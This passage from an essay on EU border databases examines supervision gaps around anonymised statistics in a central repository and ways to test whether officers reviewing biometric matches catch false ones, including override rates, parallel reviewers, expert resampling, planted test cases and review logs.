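The interoperability regulations also create a central repository for reporting and statistics (CRRS), which will hold anonymous figures from the databases, the sBMS, the CIR and the MID. According to Vavoula, an unpublished eu-LISA report suggests using AI on these figures to find patterns among overstayers and refused travellers. Those patterns could then shape the risk profiles for ETIAS and visa applicants.

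She argues that the repository would be a "black site" that nobody supervises until the end of 2030, when the AI Act's requirements for these systems start to apply. Anonymous data fall outside data protection law, so the national authorities and the EDPS have no power over them.

This gap is limited, because eu-LISA processes personal data when it turns personal records into anonymous figures. The EDPS can inspect that step and check whether the figures are truly anonymous. In September 2025, in a case that the EDPS had brought against an EU banking body, the CJEU held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone. eu-LISA holds the original records, so detailed figures could be anonymous to an analyst at Frontex and still be personal data at eu-LISA.

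Supervision also resumes when ETIAS applies a risk profile to an applicant, because this processes her personal data. The passenger-data judgment supports the supervisors' right to examine the criteria, and the ETIAS Guidance Board has already commented on how Frontex will design those criteria. The AI Act's bans on certain practices already apply, and the 2030 deadline covers only AI components that start operating before August 2027.

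This leaves the analysis in between, where a program looks for patterns in anonymous figures. If one airport failed to record exits on its flights to Brazil for a month, Brazilians would appear to overstay more often than they do, and a risk profile built on those figures could count against future applicants. A Brazilian traveller can ask for her own missing exit to be added, but no one has a personal right to correct an anonymous total. The EDPS doesn't have to wait until 2030 to ask eu-LISA whether it recalculates its statistics after such corrections.

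## Testing whether human review works

To find out whether officers reject false matches, a supervisor has to measure what they do, and each of the available measures can mislead.

### Procedures and outcomes

Langer and colleagues, who compared checklists with tests of overseers' performance, warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an authority can always claim that its own is the best possible. As a compromise, they propose starting with a checklist and running a test if the result is unclear. This approach suits border matching poorly, because a border post where officers confirm every match could pass the checklist without raising doubt, and so never be tested. An authority should instead test reviewers wherever a match can lead to detention or refusal of entry.

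The EDPS's guidance on human oversight of automated decisions, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), calls oversight effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". The EDPS wants regular external audits of both operators and software. Auditors should examine how much operators rely on the system's output, whether they form their own judgement before seeing it, and whether they have the time and information to intervene. The guidance expressly offers no legal interpretation.

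In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves. Most of its items are procedures, but some are measurements, such as the error detection rate, the frequency of overrides and the rate at which operators disagree. The EDPS does not intend it as a formal compliance test. The most obvious place to use it is Frontex, whose staff will clear the first backlog of yellow links.

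### The share of matches rejected

The easiest measure of human review is how often reviewers override the system. Spanish police use the Viogén program to estimate the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement is. A 95% agreement rate doesn't show how independent that judgement is, and the same is true in biometric matching.

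Suppose officers review 1,000 candidate matches and reject 50. If two-thirds of the candidates are false, as in the earlier EES example, the officers confirmed about 617 of the 667 false matches, even if every rejection was correct. If only 5% are false, the officers may have caught all 50 false matches, but they could also have rejected 50 genuine matches and confirmed every false one.

With π for the share of candidates that are false, a for the share of false candidates that officers reject and b for the share of genuine ones they wrongly reject:

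rejection rate = π × a + (1 − π) × b

The passport officers tested in Sydney rejected 86% of false photographs and 6% of genuine ones. Equally accurate officers in different offices would have very different overall rejection rates if the proportion of false photographs varied widely between those offices.

| Share of candidates that are false | False candidates in 1,000 | Total rejections | Genuine matches among the rejections |
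|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 667 | 594 | 20 |
| 5% | 50 | 100 | 57 |
| 2% | 20 | 76 | 59 |

In the second row, more than half of the rejections are mistakes. A manager who set officers a target for rejections could therefore make their work worse. Managers can also reduce the number of rejections. The EDPS describes Polish employment offices where staff could override a program that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

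New software can also change the rate. Dutch police search for unknown suspects' faces with a system called CATCH, and experts decide whether any candidate matches. In 2024 they recognised someone in 499 of 884 usable images, or 56%, up from 20% in 2022, according to Security Management's *Meer gezichten herkend van onbekende verdachten*. The police had introduced a new algorithm between those years. An auditor who still expected experts to find nobody in 80% of cases would have wrongly suspected them of becoming careless.

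Eurodac is the only central database with a public count of the hits that experts reject. Countries reported 173 false hits in 2024, according to eu-LISA's *Eurodac annual activity report 2024*. Asylum and immigration searches produced about 820,000 hits that year, so experts rejected roughly one in 4,700.

That tiny share could be right, because so many asylum applicants are already in the database. Judging it requires knowing the software's false positive rate. The hit totals suggest that perhaps 350,000 of the year's nearly 1.2 million searches concerned people with no earlier record. At the 0.1% false positive rate allowed for the EES, those searches would have returned about 350 false hits, twice as many as countries reported. So either Eurodac's false positive rate was about 0.05%, half the EES limit, or experts missed or failed to report many false hits.

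The number of reported false hits also depends on countries' reporting habits. A Commission report reproduced by EU Monitor lists one false hit for 2007, the first reported from a full set of fingerprints since Eurodac began. Countries had to verify hits then but did not have to report false ones. Reported false hits rose from 111 in 2022 to 212 in 2023, while the number of fingerprint sets sent to Eurodac rose by only 20%. eu-LISA doesn't explain the jump. Since June 2026, an expert has had to check a fingerprint hit only "where necessary", so future figures might fall just because experts check fewer hits.

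A supervisor can compare the number of candidates officers reject with the number of false candidates the software is expected to produce. If a border post runs 20,000 searches for new visitors at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 20 false candidates should reach its officers, though chance alone could make that 12 or 28. If the officers rejected only two, someone should visit the post. The calculation needs only the number of searches, the number of rejections and the error rate that eu-LISA already measures every month. It can't show that a post with 20 rejections is reviewing matches correctly, because its officers may have rejected some true matches and accepted some false ones.

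### Time per case

A very short review is good evidence of carelessness, since nobody can compare four fingerprints in one second. A supervisor can learn little from longer review times, because an easy match may need only three seconds, and a ten-minute review may include eight minutes spent on another traveller.

An officer's average review time doesn't show whether she spends longer on difficult cases. Nine reviews of two seconds and one of 100 seconds average nearly the same as ten reviews of 12 seconds, but the first pattern could come from an officer who recognises the one difficult case. It would be more useful to compare her time on easy matches with her time on those with poor images or conflicting names. If she spends three seconds on both, she probably isn't looking at what makes the second group harder. But officers who know that supervisors measure their time can leave a case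 open while doing something else.

### When two reviewers disagree

The EDPS distinguishes two ways of using a second reviewer. In a sequential check, the second reviewer sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel check, both reviewers decide without knowing the other's answer. Only a parallel check produces a disagreement rate worth measuring, because in a sequential check the first decision influences the second reviewer.

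Two officers with the Sydney error rates, working independently on the 149 candidates in the EES example, would disagree on about 30 of them. If a real pair never disagreed over that many cases, either one was copying the other or both were confirming every candidate. A low disagreement rate is less informative when nearly all candidates are genuine matches and easy to judge.

Disagreements can also help estimate how many errors both officers missed, using a method ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose an examiner confirms that each officer correctly rejected 86 false matches, and that 74 of these were rejected by both. The estimated total number of false matches is 86 × 86 ÷ 74, or about 100. The officers caught 98 between them, so both missed about two.

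The method assumes that the officers make mistakes independently. In the earlier example where 20 of the 100 false matches were difficult, the lists would share about 77 cases. The estimated total would then drop to 96, which implies that both officers missed one false match, when they actually missed five. A supervisor should treat the result as a minimum.

The Dutch police procedure for CATCH comes close to what such an audit needs. The police recheck rejections as well as possible matches. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, if the first expert finds no match in the candidate list, a second expert examines the list without using the first expert's findings. If the first expert finds a possible match, two others investigate it independently and the first takes no further part.

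CATCH also has a database of foreign nationals. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that when two experts reach different conclusions about a face from this database, the police report the more conservative one. This protects the person in the photograph, but the final report may not show that the experts disagreed, so an auditor needs both original answers. At the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), three people always examine the faces independently, according to an NFI expert interviewed in Security Management's *Computer helpt NFI-deskundigen bij gezichtsvergelijkingen op foto's*.

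Having three experts examine every face would be impossible at a passport desk, but a border force could have a second person independently review a few hundred past cases a year.

### Re-examination by experts

If a trained examiner rechecks a sample of decisions, her answers can serve as a fairly good substitute for the correct ones, at least for fingerprints. She should not see the officer's decision or the software's. The EDPS gives sampling 10% of decision logs as an example and wants samples to include different outcomes, which for matching means both rejected and confirmed candidates.

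A 10% sample can easily miss a small number of serious errors. Suppose a country's officers confirm 1,000 matches in a year and 20 are wrong. A sample of 100 would contain two wrong matches on average, but it would contain none about one time in eight.

The sample also makes careless officers look accurate when most candidates are genuine. In an asylum office where 2% of candidates are false, an officer who confirms every candidate is right 98% of the time. To see how she handles 30 false candidates, an examiner would have to review about 1,500 cases.

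The EDPS recommends sampling a larger share of cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and choosing samples that can reveal differences between groups. At the border, a supervisor could review every refusal based on a match under a different name but only a small sample of routine confirmations, then weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

The EDPS objects to sampling mainly because it comes after the decision. A traveller may already be home when an examiner discovers the mistake, and people outside the sample get no second look. This is a good reason not to replace review before action with sampling. Sampling can still be a good way to test that review, and the authority can still correct the records in cases the examiner finds to be wrong.

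### Known false matches among real ones

Placing false matches among real cases is the most direct test of whether reviewers catch errors, because the tester already knows the right answers. Airport security uses similar software, called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they found or missed them. The EDPS presents it as a way to keep overseers attentive when real errors are rare. EU aviation security rules, in the version published by Gibraltar Laws, include a section on it. The method would also give border guards feedback, which they seldom get.

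If reviewers accept a share p of false matches, the chance that they accept none of n planted ones is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If reviewers accept none of 300 planted false matches, the share of false matches they accept in general is probably below 1%. If they accept none of 30, the test shows only that this share is probably below about 10%. At 10%, they would confirm about ten of the 100 false candidates in the EES example.

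A small test is also imprecise when it finds some failures. Four acceptances out of 30 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 31%. Forty out of 300, the same proportion, narrow the range to about 10–18%.

Few guards will ever see 300 test cases, but a border force could give three each to 100 guards. The combined results would measure the force as a whole but reveal almost nothing about any one guard. The tester also has to include genuine matches, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. The false matches must be as hard to detect as those the software really produces, because reviewers could score well on obvious mismatches and still miss the software's actual errors.

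### Who already tests this way

The closest model is the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas. The Center (2016) explained that accreditation requires periodic proficiency tests, but that analysts in every American crime laboratory know when they are being tested. It began to mix test material into normal casework so that its analysts could not tell a test from a real case.

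*Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers about two and a half years of blind proficiency tests in the fingerprint section, with 376 prints in 144 cases. The examiners had to decide whether each print was good enough to search in an automated identification system, according to CSAFE (2025), an American forensic statistics research centre that funded the work. The tests therefore covered reviewers and software together, as a border test should. The examiners made no false identifications, according to a summary on Digital Podcast.

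Dividing 3 by 376 gives an upper limit of about 0.8%, but the real limit is higher if some prints were too poor to search or produced no false candidate for the examiner to accept. The result shows that blind testing is feasible, but because it comes from specialists in a laboratory, it does not show how border guards would perform.

Gardner and colleagues note that analysts who know about a test may behave differently from usual. Open tests are still useful, though. The EDPS suggests periodically testing operators without the system's help, which would reveal those who can't compare faces well. Running both open and hidden tests would distinguish lack of skill from lack of care. For example, if guards accept 10% of false matches in an open test and 40% in a hidden one, they have the skill, and the authority should look at queues, staffing and the screen before paying for more training.

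### Obstacles to a fair test

A guard at a desk would notice a planted face at once because it wouldn't match the traveller in front of her, so a hidden test there would need staff posing as travellers, with prepared records. *Human review*, audit guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a similar method: "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. Hidden tests are much simpler in a back office that works only from images. Eurodac's fingerprint experts would be good candidates for such tests, as would Frontex's unit for yellow links once it starts work.

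Realistic test material is hard to get lawfully. Volunteers can supply lookalike faces but not false fingerprint matches. At the threshold calculated earlier for a database of 100 million people, about one comparison in 100 billion produces a false match, so the roughly 50 million pairs formed by 10,000 volunteers would almost certainly contain none.

The live databases produce pairs of fingerprints that the software wrongly matches, and countries reported 940 such false hits in Eurodac from 2017 to 2024. But these fingerprints belong to asylum seekers, who gave them for another purpose. The current Eurodac law also requires countries to erase the result of a false match, with good reason, since it could harm the person again. A legislature could allow a small, protected set of these pairs to be used for testing, without names or case details. Until then, a tester might have to use volunteers'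 prints with a lower matching threshold, and accept that the false matches will be easier for reviewers to spot than those from the live databases.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepts planting anomalies to test reviewers only where this doesn't affect individuals or worsen the operators' performance. A national authority should therefore add them to its own reviewers' screens, not to the central database, where officers in other countries could find them. The software should identify a case as a test as soon as the reviewer decides, before anyone records a refusal or alerts the police. At two minutes each, 300 test cases would take ten hours, a small amount for a national service, though reviewers would still have to fit them between real cases.

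Reviewers need to trust the purpose of the test. If a guard expects to be punished for one mistake, she may warn colleagues about tests or start rejecting genuine matches to be safe. The EDPS favours looking for the causes of failures instead of scapegoating.

Some decisions have no agreed answer to test against. Whether two sets of fingerprints come from one person has a correct answer, even if an examiner can't always find it, but a red link also depends on the undefined term "unjustified". Two officials who disagree about a red link may therefore both have good reasons. A supervisor can test whether they found the relevant facts, but should not score either official as wrong until the authority has set written criteria.

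### A minimum record of each review

The ICO expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it. At a border, the log also has to cover confirmations, because the most harmful error is a guard wrongly confirming a match, which involves no override.

Free-text reasons are of limited use because a guard who must write one may invent it afterwards. According to the NFI's guide to its methods, *Algemene onderzoeksmethode vergelijking van gezichtsbeelden* (2025), quick face comparison at a border means judging the face as a whole within seconds. The NFI says that people who judge faces this way often can't explain how they reached their conclusion, and puts the error rate at 30% or more even with ideal images. It is better to record what the guard looked at and what the traveller told her, and to let the system fill in as much as possible.

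| What to record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The two images or sets of prints, or a reliable way to retrieve them, with their quality scores | Give the same comparison to an examiner |
| Similarity score, threshold and software version | Separate close calls from clear ones, and notice the effect of an update |
| What the screen showed, which images and documents the reviewer opened, and when | Check whether she had the evidence and used it |
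| Any judgement she made before seeing the system's answer or a colleague's | Measure how far either one changed her mind |
| Her decision: same person, different people or unsure | Calculate rejection and referral rates |
| A short reason from a fixed list, and the traveller's explanation | Compare similar cases and find ignored objections |
| A code for each reviewer, and whether the second saw the first decision | Find patterns without exposing names, and tell parallel checks from sequential ones |
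| What happened next, including any refusal, appeal or correction | Find errors that came to light later |

Most of this is a few lines of data per case. The images are the sensitive part, and keeping them all would create another biometric archive. An authority could keep images from refusals until the appeal deadline has passed, and images from a random sample of other cases until an examiner has seen them. Because the central logs are kept for at most one year, the authority would have to draw the sample before they are deleted.

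This would need a change in the law for first-time visitors like Daniel Reyes, because the EES does not keep their fingerprints when they are refused entry over an alert that already has biometrics. An examiner who later drew such a case for a sample would have nothing to compare with the alert.
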